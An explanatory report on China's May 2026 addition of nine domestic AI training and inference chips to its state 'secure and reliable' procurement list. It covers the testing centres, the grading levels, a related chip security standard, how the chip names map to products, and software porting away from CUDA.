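# China's certification of nine domestic AI chips for state procurement

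## What happened on 26 May 2026, and the programme behind it

On 26 May 2026 two Chinese state testing centres announced that nine Chinese-designed AI chips had passed a government assessment of security and reliability. The announcement was notice No. 2 of 2026 in a series that names the products the state rates as "secure and reliable" (*anquan kekao*, often shortened to Anke). Together the notices make up the secure-and-reliable list, which government bodies and state-owned companies consult when they buy computing equipment.

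The list had existed since December 2023, but it had no category for AI chips until the May notice added "AI training and inference chips". The nine products come from seven companies, according to DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026): two each from Huawei and Alibaba, and one each from Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. All nine received Level I, the lowest of three grades. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the certification runs for three years from publication, so it lapses in May 2029 unless the makers renew it. The same notice also included database results, which drew much less attention. Several well-known chipmakers were missing, most conspicuously Cambricon. The next notice, No. 3 of 2026, graded two more AI chips later in the year.

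### The two testing centres

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Centre, or CNITSEC, leads the programme. Its English-language profile, *China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center* (2017), dates its founding to 1998 and describes a mandate from the central government, under which it searches for security flaws, tests products and whole systems, and rates the companies and professionals who sell security services. It also runs the China National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of known flaws in software and hardware. By 2017 it reported having done hundreds of national security reviews, and it had drawn up a risk-assessment framework for Party and government departments, critical infrastructure and large state-owned companies. The centre therefore had experience vetting technology for state customers well before the list began.

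It is less clear which part of the state the centre answers to. The profile names no parent ministry, and neither does CNITSEC's official notice of results, *测评公告（2024年第33号）* (2024). According to the notice, *zhongyang* approved the centre's creation, but that word can mean the Communist Party leadership as well as the central government.

Foreign researchers are more definite. The security company Recorded Future, in *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, called CNITSEC an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Kozy (2022), in *Adam Kozy Testimony*, a statement to a US congressional commission, identified it as the ministry's 13th Bureau and listed the bureau's role in finding software flaws as one of the advantages of the ministry's hackers. The Atlantic Council has described a separate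 Beijing evaluation centre as that bureau's Beijing office, which is consistent with Kozy's identification but does not prove it. A later report by Recorded Future (2025) refers to the "former 13th Bureau", so the ministry has probably reorganised since and the number may be out of date. No Chinese document confirms these identifications, but they agree with one another, and CNITSEC very probably belongs to the ministry. If so, a chipmaker that applies for a listing submits its core technology to a branch of an intelligence service.

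The second body is the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Centre. DIGITIMES translates its name as the China National Security Technology Evaluation Center, which omits "secrecy" (*baomi*), meaning here the protection of state secrets. Li describes the two centres as responsible for assessing information security and secrecy. The centre's most plausible parent is the National Administration of State Secrets Protection, but this is inferred from their shared name and subject, and the evidence is weaker than for CNITSEC's parent. According to *National Administration of State Secrets Protection* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the agency dates from 1988 and also serves as the office of the Party's Central Secrecy Commission.

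The pairing suggests that the state wants assurance about security and supply. The two centres specialise in hidden flaws and leaked secrets, and their joint assessment also covers the company behind the product and its ability to keep supplying it. An ordinary product test would measure things such as a chip's speed or whether it overheats.

### What an AI training and inference chip does

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. To process an input, each layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes a new list *y* by multiplying and adding:

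*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ

Here the *w*'s are the layer's parameters. The layer then applies a simple function to each result and passes the list on. Each sum is simple, but a large model has billions of parameters and needs an enormous number of sums. The job is manageable because the sums within a layer do not depend on each other. A chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on thousands of them at once, provided its memory can deliver the numbers fast enough.

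A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in every computer, has far fewer cores than an AI chip, but they are powerful and designed to carry out long, varied sequences of instructions. In a server, the CPU runs the operating system and the database, while the AI chip beside it handles the multiplications. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed to draw images, also suit this work well. Nvidia, the American market leader, sells GPUs, and Moore Threads, Biren and MetaX design them too. Huawei built its Ascend line for AI from the outset.

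Training is the stage that sets the parameters. The chip runs examples through the model and measures the error *L* between the model's outputs and the desired ones. It then calculates how *L* would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a small step η in the direction that lowers the error:

*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*

The cycle repeats a vast number of times. For the largest models, this takes thousands of linked chips weeks or months, so the connections between chips matter nearly as much as the chips themselves.

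Inference is the use of a finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and the chip performs only the first half of the cycle, from input to output, once for every word or fragment of a word that a chatbot produces. A single request takes little computation, but the total grows with the number of users. A ministry that wants an assistant for drafting documents will usually take a model that someone else has trained and buy hardware only to run it. The new category covers both training and inference, so a buyer cannot tell from the category alone whether a listed chip could train a large model or only run one.

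### Xinchuang

The demand for such a list comes from Xinchuang, the state's broad, long-running campaign to replace foreign hardware and software in government and other sensitive systems. The name is a contraction of the Chinese for "information technology application innovation". *AI晶片納入陸認證體系* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site UDN, describes the campaign as a response to technological competition between states and threats to information security. Switching to Chinese products is supposed to address the risks that a foreign supplier might stop delivering or that its product might contain a weakness a foreign government can exploit.

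According to a South China Morning Post report preserved in World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips*, Xinchuang began as a policy slogan. Alibaba, one of the seven certified companies, owns the newspaper, as the report discloses. The programme's early targets were American suppliers of basic office computing technology: Intel and AMD for CPUs, and Oracle for databases. Government purchasing under the programme sped up around 2020, and after 2022 the programme spread to finance, energy, telecommunications and other industries with close ties to the state.

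Agencies that replace one foreign component usually end up replacing others. Software written for one family of processors often will not run on another until programmers rebuild it, so an agency that changes its CPUs may also need a different operating system, and then versions of its databases and office programs that work with both. This helps explain how a campaign against a few foreign suppliers grew into a market for servers, office software and middleware (programs that connect applications to the systems beneath them).

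Xinchuang's spread after 2022 also changed its typical customer. Government offices mostly buy desktop machines and a few servers, while banks, power companies and telecoms carriers run the large data centres where AI chips go. By the time the testing centres turned to AI hardware, Xinchuang already covered the state-linked buyers most likely to want a lot of it.

### How the list began

Buyers told to prefer secure domestic products need to know which products qualify, and few provincial departments could examine a processor's design themselves. With a central assessment, they do not have to try, and they can cite the certificate if anyone later questions their choice.

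The testing centres published their first results in December 2023, for CPUs, operating systems and centralised databases (which keep their records on one system, unlike distributed databases, which spread them over many machines). Xinchuang had concentrated on these layers from the start. Companies apply voluntarily, and the centres assess the maker's core technology, security safeguards and capacity to keep developing the product, according to UDN's *大陸9款國產AI晶片通過安全測評 寒武紀未在列*, which draws on CNITSEC's website. Results lapse after three years, so the first ones expire in December 2026 if that term applied from the beginning.

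Version 3.0 of the centres' assessment guide extended the scope to AI training and inference chips, and to the controller chips in laser and inkjet printers. The printer chips offer a clue to the centres' reasoning, because a printer handles the full text of every document it prints, which makes its controller an obvious concern for anyone guarding secrets. An AI server that drafts or summarises official papers raises the same concern on a larger scale. Until May 2026, a state-linked buyer of such a server could look up its CPU, operating system and database on the list, but not its AI chip.

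### Why AI chips came next

Unreliable foreign supply and growing demand inside the state made AI chips the obvious addition. The United States first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later and has revised them repeatedly since, so Chinese buyers could not count on Nvidia's best products or on the terms for the lesser ones. Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026) quotes Rupert Hoogewerf, whose Hurun Report ranks Chinese companies, as saying that the tighter American limits were part of the reason chip firms took seven of the top ten places in his AI ranking for 2025. Analysts quoted in Sing Tao Headline's *内地首将「AI训练推理晶片」纳国测 9款齐入围 天数及壁仞股价曾升一成* (2026) pointed to the spread of large models in government, defence and finance, and concluded that Beijing now treats the security of AI hardware as seriously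 as that of databases and operating systems. The timing probably has less to do with shortage than with the fact that a supply Washington can cut off at any time is a poor foundation for government systems, even while it is open. By December 2025 President Trump was planning to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China, as Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers* noted, but China kept building up domestic suppliers. A week before the May announcement, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, said it would guide Chinese AI models to adapt to Chinese chips.

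### What a listing is

The list certifies nine products. The May announcement did not commit any agency to buy them, set a quota or ban anyone from buying foreign chips, including Nvidia's. MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026), a regulatory news service's summary of the official statement, describes an evaluation of the products and their developers that covers design, manufacture, supply and maintenance, and it mentions no duty on buyers.

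Press coverage often went further. The South China Morning Post wrote that people widely regard the centres' approvals as the "definitive procurement catalogue" for Party and government agencies, centrally owned state companies and other state-linked customers. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* (2026) relayed that report and called the approvals a de facto catalogue. Li called them a "passport". These phrases may well capture how buyers are likely to behave, but any obligation on buyers has to come from a procurement rule or the terms of a particular tender. Later in its report, the South China Morning Post more cautiously described the list as one of several mechanisms behind the localisation drive. It expected a listing to count most in Xinchuang purchases, since agencies and state companies there often demand formal certification.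 Cloud companies, which buy most of the AI chips in the commercial market, choose mainly on performance, software, availability and cost.

One of those other mechanisms is easy to confuse with this list because it is also called Xinchuang and also covers AI chips. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Beijing had put AI processors on a government-approved list of suppliers. According to Stratfor's *China* (2025), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued that list, rather than either testing centre. Tom's Hardware named only Huawei and Cambricon as being on it, while Stratfor's summary of the same Financial Times report added "other Chinese companies". The quickest way to tell the two lists apart is by Cambricon, which was on the ministry's list in December but not on the testing centres' list in May.

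## How a chip is assessed and graded

### From application to listing

A maker applies to both testing centres, which accept applications in two periods each year, according to UDN. The centres then test the product and review the company behind it, in principle within 90 working days, a little over four months. The three-year term begins when they publish the result in a numbered notice.

Applying is voluntary, so a chip's absence from the list does not show that it failed. An anonymous source made this point to the South China Morning Post after the May announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *China certifies nine domestic AI chips for government procurement*. The notices name the products that passed, so readers cannot tell whether a missing chip was rejected or never submitted.

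The 90 days are a target, and public summaries of the procedure do not specify whether the count pauses while a company supplies a missing document or fixes a fault. They also describe no separate renewal process, so a maker presumably has to apply again to keep its listing. For the nine chips certified in May 2026, that would mean applying by about January 2029 to avoid a gap. In *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位*, a commentary for the Chinese technology site IT168, 陶 (2026) interprets the three-year limit as pressure on companies to keep investing in their certified products. Each new model needs its own assessment. Huawei's Ascend 950 passed separately in September 2026, four months after the older Ascend 910.

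By that September the centres had issued three notices in one year, although they accept applications only twice a year. They do not appear to have explained this, but the rule limits only when companies may apply, so the centres can publish the results of one application period in any number of notices. They may well have divided the results by product type. The May notice (No. 2) covered AI chips and databases but not CPUs, while No. 3 graded both CPUs and AI chips. If No. 1 and No. 2 came from the same application period, two periods would account for all three notices.

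The dates suggest that the companies added in September applied before they saw the May list, unless the centres worked faster than their target of 90 working days. 美通社's *兆芯开胜KH-50000服务器CPU成功通过国家安全可靠Ⅱ级测评* (2026), a press release from the CPU maker Zhaoxin carried on 21 September, describes notice No. 3 as recent. Fewer than 90 working days separate 26 May from 21 September.

### What version 3.0 covers

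The three headings of version 3.0 (core technology, security safeguards and continued development) are older than the AI chip category. The Digital Policy Alert database entry *Adopted CNITSEC Safety and Reliability Assessment Work Guide for IT Products (Trial)* dates the trial version of the guide to 4 March 2024 and lists the same three. The centres had published their first results in December 2023, so either an earlier text existed or they wrote up the procedure after they began using it. *安可测评结果出炉，信创订单有望释放* (何 and 黄, 2024), from Caixin Securities, described the assessment in almost the same words that CNITSEC's website used two years later, but did not include AI chips or printer controllers. The centres therefore judged AI chips within a framework they had built for CPUs, operating systems and databases. Guosheng Securities, whose analysis UDN cites, refers to new requirements for AI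 chips in V3.0, so the guide probably contains some text written for them, though it is unclear how much.

"Core technology" is the vaguest heading, and the best public example of what it might mean is a CPU. When Loongson launched its 3C6000 processor in June 2025, the state broadcaster's report *新一代国产CPU发布!无需依赖任何国外授权技术* (央视新闻, 2025) stressed that the chip already had a secure-and-reliable grade. Hu Weiwu, Loongson's chief designer, said that the chip used no foreign licences, did not depend on any foreign supply chain, and was developed entirely by the company, from the instruction set (the commands a processor can carry out) to the IP cores (blocks of circuit design that many chip companies license from someone else). Such a maker can repair or change its design without asking permission, and no foreign government can order a licensor to cut it off.

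AI chips have the same kind of dependencies. Their makers may, for example, license the circuits that connect a chip to its memory or to other chips. The chips also need a compiler, a program that translates an AI model into instructions for a particular chip. A company that does not control the compiler for its chips will struggle to fix its faults.

The continued development heading concerns the company more than the chip. A designer with an excellent AI chip can still fail to deliver it if a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) refuses the order, if the designer cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that sits beside the processor), or if the designer runs out of money. A state agency that has rebuilt its software around the chip would then have no replacements and no one to repair its faults. Two chips with identical circuits could in principle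 receive different results if only one came from a well-funded company with a secure supply.

Summaries of V3.0 give the least detail about security safeguards and list no specific tests for them. Given what the two centres specialise in, this heading very likely covers hidden functions, leaks and resistance to tampering.

### What changed in version 4.0

陶 discusses the September 2026 results in terms of a newer guide, V4.0, and gives the only detailed public account of it. That account may be unreliable, because the article also describes No. 3 as the first notice with a separate category for AI chips, which No. 2 had introduced in May. The article doesn't date V4.0. If the September applicants applied in May or earlier, V4.0 either existed by then or replaced V3.0 during their assessments.

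By 陶's account, an assessment for the highest grade under V4.0 covers five matters:

- whether the key steps of design, development and production take place inside China
- whether the product complies with intellectual property rules
- whether its supply chain can keep delivering
- whether the maker has disclosed known risks
- how it maintains the product after sale

V3.0 already covered supply and maintenance. The checks on location, intellectual property and known risks do not appear in summaries of V3.0, so they are the most likely changes. However, assessors may already have been asking about them before V4.0 put them in writing.

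The location check could matter a great deal for AI chips. 陶's word for "inside China" is *jingnei*, which in Chinese regulations normally means the mainland and excludes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. A processor that a Shanghai company designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan would therefore have at least one production step outside the mainland. 陶 does not explain which steps count as key, or whether a single step outside the mainland is enough to rule out a grade.

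陶 illustrates the intellectual property question with the x86 instruction set, which Intel created and most desktop computers and servers use. Zhaoxin and Hygon sell x86 CPUs, which customers such as banks and energy companies like because they can keep their existing software. Both companies' newest processors received Level II in September. 陶 doubts that a design based on an x86 licence could pass Level III, which examines domestic development more closely. The doubt concerns Hygon's CPUs, which are a separate product line from its AI chip.

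A recent case shows why such an assessment should include disclosure of known risks. In August 2026 Loongson published a statement about side-channel flaws in some of its 3-series processors, which a paper at the academic conference USENIX Security had described. A side-channel attack recovers secrets from by-products of a computation, such as its duration or the chip's power use. According to TechWeb's *龙芯中科发布安全声明* (2026), Loongson confirmed a risk of data leaks and sent out patches. The following month two Loongson 3-series processors received Level III. They may not be among the affected models, and there is no evidence that the flaws affected the grading. But a duty to disclose known risks assumes that a certified product can have some, and researchers can find more after certification.

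### The three levels

Public accounts of the guide rank the levels but do not define them. Level I is the entry grade, and Level II indicates greater reliability. Level III, the highest, involves the thorough review that 陶 describes. No AI chip had reached Level III by the September 2026 notice.

The history of the grades shows that Level I is the lowest, but some coverage has treated it as the highest. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Nine Domestic AI Chips Earn Top‑Tier Security Certification* says the nine chips received the "highest" rating, an easy mistake to make because the first grade is the best in many rankings. DIGITIMES correctly reported that the chips had received "only" Level I.

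The centres introduced levels for CPUs in May 2024. 缪 (2024), an analyst at Tianfeng Securities, reported at the time in *国测二期目录出炉，信创或迎供需共振* that Level II ranked above Level I. A year later, 央视新闻 said Loongson's 3C6000 had received Level II, the highest grade then in force. Level III first appeared in a September 2026 notice, which listed Huawei's Ascend 950 at Level II. If Level I were the top grade, Huawei's new chip would have done worse than the two older Ascends that passed in May at Level I.

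CNITSEC (中国信息安全测评中心) also numbers levels this way in a separate scheme for companies that sell security engineering services. Level one requires two staff with the centre's professional certificate. Level three normally requires at least 12, plus more than 30 million yuan of completed projects over three years.

The first AI chips received lower grades overall than the first CPUs. When the centres first graded CPUs, ten of the 14 newly listed products received Level II and four received Level I, by 缪's count. Two years later, all nine AI chips received Level I. AI chips may depend more heavily on foreign technology or come from younger companies, or the centres may have chosen to start the new category at the lowest level regardless of each product's merits. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because seven very different companies received the same grade, including Huawei,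 whose CPUs had been receiving Level II since at least 2024. If the centres did limit AI chips to Level I, the limit lasted only until September.

The effort a company puts into its application may also affect a chip's grade. In September, Huawei's server CPU received Level III and its desktop processor Level II. 陶 suspects that Huawei prioritized the server chip, and that the gap need not reflect a technical weakness in the desktop one. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to read too much into a difference of one level.

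### Speed and whole systems

The grade does not measure speed, and 陶 warns against equating it with competitiveness. The 3C6000 held the highest grade then available, but Hu put its performance at the level of mainstream products from 2023 or 2024. UDN's report on the nine AI chips says Chinese inference chips still trail the newest foreign GPUs in performance per card and energy efficiency, and that their less mature software makes switching expensive. None of these weaknesses falls under the three headings as the centres describe them. A buyer who wants to know how fast a given model will run on a listed chip has to test it or rely on someone else's benchmark.

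The assessment also grades each product separately, so a chip's grade applies only to the chip. A cluster for training AI models joins hundreds or thousands of AI chips to CPUs, storage and network switches, and runs software that divides the work among them. MLex's summary of the assessment's scope mentions no network equipment or cluster management software. An intruder who took over the management software could copy a model or change its training data without exploiting any flaw in the chips. 陶 thinks that even a chip certified at Level II would leave a great deal of engineering and compliance work to do before a security assessment of the cluster around it.

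### An industry standard with published tests

A technical security standard for data-centre AI chips, T/CSAC 024-2025, took effect two days after the May notice. The Cyber Security Association of China, an industry association, had published it the previous November. The full text, 中国网络空间安全协会's *数据中心人工智能加速芯片安全技术规范* (2025), is public. It contains 19 requirements in seven areas, with a test method for each requirement. Eleven are mandatory for a chip that claims to meet the standard, and eight are recommendations.

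| Area | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A unique identifier | An identity certificate rooted in the hardware; resistance to side-channel attacks; resistance to fault injection |
| Interfaces | A way to shut off debugging ports; no route around the protections to internal memory; authentication on debugging and serial ports | None |
| Firmware | No serious flaw that has been public for over six months, and a process for handling flaws; backup and recovery; verification of updates; a block on returning to older versions | Verification at start-up; access control for the start-up firmware |
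| Secure storage | Protected storage on the chip for keys | None |
| Cryptography | At least Level 1 of the cryptography standard GM/T 0008-2012 | None |
| Fault detection | Detection of power loss, broken links and damaged firmware, with an alarm or log entry | None |
| Data protection | None | A built-in root key; encryption of models and data; a trusted execution environment |

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. Fault injection means disturbing the chip's voltage, clock frequency or temperature so that it skips a security check. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area where the chip can process data that other software on the machine cannot read.

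To check the protection of updates, the tester tries to install an altered firmware file and then an older version, and the chip must refuse both. To check recovery, the tester can cut the power halfway through an update, after which the chip must repair its firmware and start normally. In the side-channel test, an instrument records the chip's power use or electromagnetic radiation at least 100,000 times, and the tester looks for traces of a secret key. The fault-injection test requires at least 10,000 attempts. The check for known flaws uses public catalogues, including the one CNITSEC runs.

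The assessment still relies heavily on paperwork. A maker can prove the unique identifier with its own documents and meet the cryptography requirement with a certificate from the state's commercial cryptography testing body. Everything under data protection is optional, as is resistance to side-channel attacks, though these might be among the things a ministry cares about most. A chip can therefore comply in full and still leave a model and its users' data readable in memory during processing.

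The standard is narrower and more precise than the secure-and-reliable assessment. It has no requirements about who owns the chip's technology, where the chip is made or whether the company will exist in five years. It does specify what a compliant chip has to do, and a well-equipped laboratory could repeat the tests, although some need the maker's cooperation.

The association offers the standard as a reference for evaluation and certification, so the testing centres could use it in their own review of security safeguards, but there is no public sign that they do. Neither centre is among the 23 organisations that drafted it. The drafters include Huawei, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Iluvatar CoreX, as well as Cambricon and Enflame, which had no chip on the May list. In January 2026, the national committee for cybersecurity standards adopted a second public text, its own guide to the security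 functions of AI chips. That guide also contains requirements and assessment methods, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted Network Security Standard Practice Guide*.

### What the centres have not published

A notice gives each product's name, maker and level. The centres do not appear to have released a test report for any of the nine chips, or a breakdown of results under the three headings. Public accounts of V3.0 and V4.0 contain no pass marks, weightings for the headings or thresholds between the levels.

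Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A full test report could help an attacker and would expose trade secrets. It might also name a chip's foundries and memory suppliers, which would help American officials plan further export controls. These reasons apply much less to general criteria, and CNITSEC (中国信息安全测评中心) has published criteria for graded assessments before. Its *软件供应链安全保障能力分级测评申请指南* (2025), a guide for companies seeking a grade for their software supply chain security, has separate chapters on how the levels differ and what requirements an applicant must meet.

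Without the reports, outsiders cannot check why the nine chips received Level I or which came closest to Level II. They also cannot tell how the centres treated chips that had foreign memory or were made by a foreign foundry, how much of the work was done in a laboratory rather than from the makers' documents, which known flaws the makers disclosed, or which firmware version the centres examined. Makers update firmware regularly, so by the third year of a certificate a chip may be running software that the assessors never saw. The public summaries do not mention any duty to report such changes.

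## The nine chips

The May notice identifies each AI chip by a short model name, without a memory size, speed or version number. Ministries and banks buy cards, modules or whole servers rather than bare chips, and these products often carry other names, so someone has to work out which ones contain a certified chip. That is easy for the Zhenwu M890, fairly easy for the chips from Biren, Hygon, MetaX and Moore Threads, and hard for the Zhenwu M530 and the KCC-V100X. Huawei's two names are ambiguous because each has covered several versions of a chip.

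The table gives the most likely matches. Speeds are in teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations per second) at FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Most AI chips run faster with shorter numbers but lose some accuracy, so a speed is hard to interpret without its format. A dash marks a figure missing from this table, though the maker may well have published it.

| Certified name | Maker | Likely product on sale | Design | Software | Memory | Speed at FP16 |
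|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 310 | Huawei HiSilicon | Small modules or inference cards; version unclear | Specialised | CANN | — | 8 (2018 version) |
| Ascend 910 | Huawei HiSilicon | Atlas servers; version unclear | Specialised | CANN | 32, 64 or 128GB | 256 to about 800 |
| Zhenwu M530 | Alibaba T-Head | Unclear | — | — | — | — |
| Zhenwu M890 | Alibaba T-Head | Zhenwu M890 | GPU-like | SAIL | 144GB | 600 |
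| Biren 166 | Biren | Biren 166 | GPU | BIRENSUPA | — | — |
| DCU-3G | Hygon | Probably the third-generation DCU | GPU | DTK | — | — |
| KCC-V100X | Iluvatar CoreX | Unclear | Probably GPU | — | — | — |
| MXC600 | MetaX | Probably the Xiyun C600 | GPU | MXMACA | — | — |
| PH100 | Moore Threads | Probably the chip in the MTT S5000 | GPU | MUSA | 80GB (S5000) | — |

The table omits foundries because the notice does not name them and they cannot be inferred from the chips' names.

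### Matching the names to products

**Huawei.** HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, launched the Ascend 310 in 2018 as an inference chip for cameras and other equipment outside the data centre. It used about 8 watts. Huawei later released a much more powerful 310P for server cards and a 310B for small devices. The notice lists only "Ascend 310", which could mean any of the three.

The same problem matters more with the Ascend 910, a data-centre chip for training and inference. The first version, from 2019, had 32GB of memory and ran at 256 teraflops. The 910B usually has 64GB. The 910C puts two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) in one package, with 128GB of memory, 3.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a speed of about 800 teraflops. Huawei treats these versions as one line. In a September 2025 speech, its rotating chairman Xu Zhijun went straight from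 the launch of the Ascend 910 in 2019 to the large 910C systems of 2025, according to 环球网's *华为全联接大会* (2025).

The certificate very probably refers to a later version than the 2019 chip. TSMC in Taiwan made that chip, but American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, then became the line's main manufacturer. The assessment examines continued supply, so it would be odd for it to certify until 2029 a chip that Huawei can no longer order. But the 910B and the 910C differ by a factor of two in memory, so a buyer who needs a certified product should ask for the exact part number. The Ascend 950, which passed in September, is easier to identify because it has its own name.

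**Alibaba.** The Zhenwu M890 is the best documented of the nine. T-Head presented it in May 2026, six days before the notice. *Alibaba's T-Head builds China's Nvidia alternative* (Peddie, 2026) lists 144GB of high-bandwidth memory and 0.6 petaflops (600 teraflops) at FP16.

Other reports allow a rough check of that speed. According to TrendForce (2026), the M890 has about three times the overall performance of its predecessor, the 810E. Caixin Global (2026) placed the 810E's hardware between the A800 and the H20, two chips that Nvidia adapted for China to comply with American export rules. Nvidia rates the A800 at 312 teraflops at FP16 and the H20 at 148. A third of the M890's 600 teraflops is 200, which is between those ratings, so the figures are consistent. The comparison is loose because "three times" may not refer to peak speed. 钟 (2026), in *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型*,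 relays it as a result for training driving and robotics models.

The 800 gigabytes per second given in the announcements is the speed of the connection between chips. It could easily be mistaken for memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, which is missing from 钟's list of core specifications. The same list has the chip in Alibaba's cloud service as the "M890P", and it is not clear whether this is a different chip from the certified M890.

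Alibaba sells the M890 through its cloud for training and inference. According to 聯合新聞網's *阿里平頭哥真武M890晶片商業化 已有650家外部客戶使用* (2026), banks and other financial institutions are major users of the Zhenwu series, for work such as credit risk and compliance monitoring. The same report shows that the whole series had shipped 560,000 units by April 2026, the month before the M890 appeared. Peddie mistakenly attributes that figure to the M890 alone.

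Much less is known about the M530. It does not appear in the roadmap TrendForce describes, which runs from the 810E through the M890 to the planned V900 and J900. Given its lower number, it may be a smaller chip, perhaps for inference, but this is a guess. Zhang (2026) reports in *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* that the V900 will have roughly three times the performance of the M890 and should go on sale in early 2027. The V900 will need its own assessment, so Alibaba's certified chip may soon be a generation behind its best one.

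**Biren.** The Biren 166 is certified under its product name. It is a data-centre GPU for training and inference that combines two dies of the company's earlier Biren 106 in one package, which lets Biren sell a bigger chip without designing a bigger die. Programmers use it through Biren's own platform, BIRENSUPA.

**Hygon.** Hygon calls its data-centre GPUs DCUs, and "3G" almost certainly means third generation. The September notice lists a Hygon CPU with a similar name, "C86-4G". Hygon markets the third-generation DCU as Shensuan No. 3. DCUs also do scientific computing, such as weather and physics simulations, which needs more precise numbers than AI does. Hygon makes CPUs as well, so a buyer can get a server whose CPU and DCU both come from one listed supplier.

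**Iluvatar CoreX.** It is unclear from the name KCC-V100X whether the chip belongs to Iluvatar's Tiangai line of training chips or its Zhikai line of inference chips, because the company has used "V100" in part numbers for both. The chip is unrelated to Nvidia's V100, a GPU from 2017.

Nothing public connects the Tiangai 300, Iluvatar's best-known recent product, to the certified KCC-V100X, so the Tiangai 300's test results cannot be counted as evidence about a certified chip. Iluvatar demonstrated the Tiangai 300 next to Nvidia's H200 at a media event in late October 2026. 雷峰网's *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？* covered the event. The Tiangai 300 reached 1.05 times the H200's throughput per card in a third-party test, according to 世界新聞網's *中國國產GPU性能直逼Nvidia 天垓300實測比肩H200*. Iluvatar itself limited the comparison to a particular model and setup.

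**MetaX.** MetaX uses the prefix "MX", so the MXC600 is very probably its Xiyun C600, a GPU for training and inference introduced in 2025. MetaX has promoted the chip as made by a domestic supply chain, from design to packaging. If so, it should do well on the question of where it is produced, although the claim does not identify the foundry. MetaX's software platform is called MXMACA.

**Moore Threads.** The "PH" in PH100 very likely stands for Pinghu, the company's fourth-generation architecture, which it uses in the MTT S5000, a data-centre card with 80GB of memory. Moore Threads also makes graphics cards for games, and in November 2026 it began advertising one called Lushan, with a launch planned for late December. Lushan uses the fifth-generation Huagang architecture, according to 中关村在线's *摩尔线程庐山显卡预热* (2026), so it is not the certified chip.

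Buyers can also start from the server. Inspur's computer business, a large server maker, says in a press release carried by ITBear, *浪潮计算机携手芯片伙伴通过安全可靠测评认证* (2026), that it jointly submitted most of the nine chips for assessment and that its servers widely support the certified models. It describes debugging prototypes and checking functions and security with the chipmakers. The release is advertising, but it suggests that at least some of the preparation was done on complete machines. A server maker may therefore know better than anyone else outside the testing centres which part numbers the certificates cover.

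### Two designs and the problem of CUDA

Most AI software was developed on Nvidia's chips, and much of it depends on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming them. CUDA consists of an extension to the C++ programming language, a compiler and large libraries of optimised routines. Programmers have used it since 2007. An organisation that replaces its Nvidia chips also has to replace CUDA, and the amount of work depends partly on the new chip's design.

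Programmers can use the arithmetic units in a general graphics processor for almost any computation. The processor runs the same instruction on many pieces of data at once, in groups of parallel "threads". Modern graphics processors add special circuits for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) but keep the flexible units. Biren, Hygon, MetaX and Moore Threads build chips of this kind, and so does Iluvatar in its Tiangai line.

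Huawei's Ascend chips are specialised for neural networks. Each core is built around a unit that multiplies two 16-by-16 blocks of numbers in a single step, which involves 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiplications. Smaller units do the remaining arithmetic. The software has to cut the data into blocks of the right size and bring each one into the core's small memory just before it is needed. This design uses silicon efficiently for models that spend nearly all their time multiplying large blocks of numbers, but it is less convenient when a new kind of model needs an operation the designers did not expect.

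Alibaba's chip is harder to classify. Caixin Global describes the 810E as a PPU, a "proprietary processing power unit" specifically for running large language models. Peddie calls the M890 "GPU-class", and 聯合新聞網 counts it among Alibaba's GPUs. T-Head says the architecture is for general parallel computing, so "GPU-like" is probably a fair description.

For much everyday AI software, the difference between the two designs matters little. Programmers usually write models in a framework such as PyTorch, a free toolkit that passes each operation to the chipmaker's library. If that library is complete, the program may need only a few lines changed to run on either design. 钟 reports Alibaba's claim that PyTorch and several other popular frameworks run on the M890 without changes to customers' code.

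Problems start with kernels, the small programs that run on the chip itself. Developers who want more speed than the framework offers write their own in CUDA, for example for attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the words before it. Most of a kernel's structure carries over to a general graphics processor. A conversion tool can replace the CUDA commands with the chip's equivalents, and the developer then recompiles the program. Moore Threads offers such a tool, MUSIFY, and Hygon's toolkit follows the approach of AMD, Nvidia's main American rival.

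Conversion needs the original source code, which a buyer of commercial software may not have. The converted kernel may also run slowly or produce wrong results. For example, Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32, and a kernel that relies on that number can fail on a chip that uses groups of 64.

The kernel often can't be converted for an Ascend chip because its plan for dividing the work assumes threads. Engineers have to rewrite it for CANN, Huawei's platform, and decide for themselves how to split and move the data. Huawei has a large staff to do this for popular models, but a hospital or provincial office with one unusual program doesn't have that staff.

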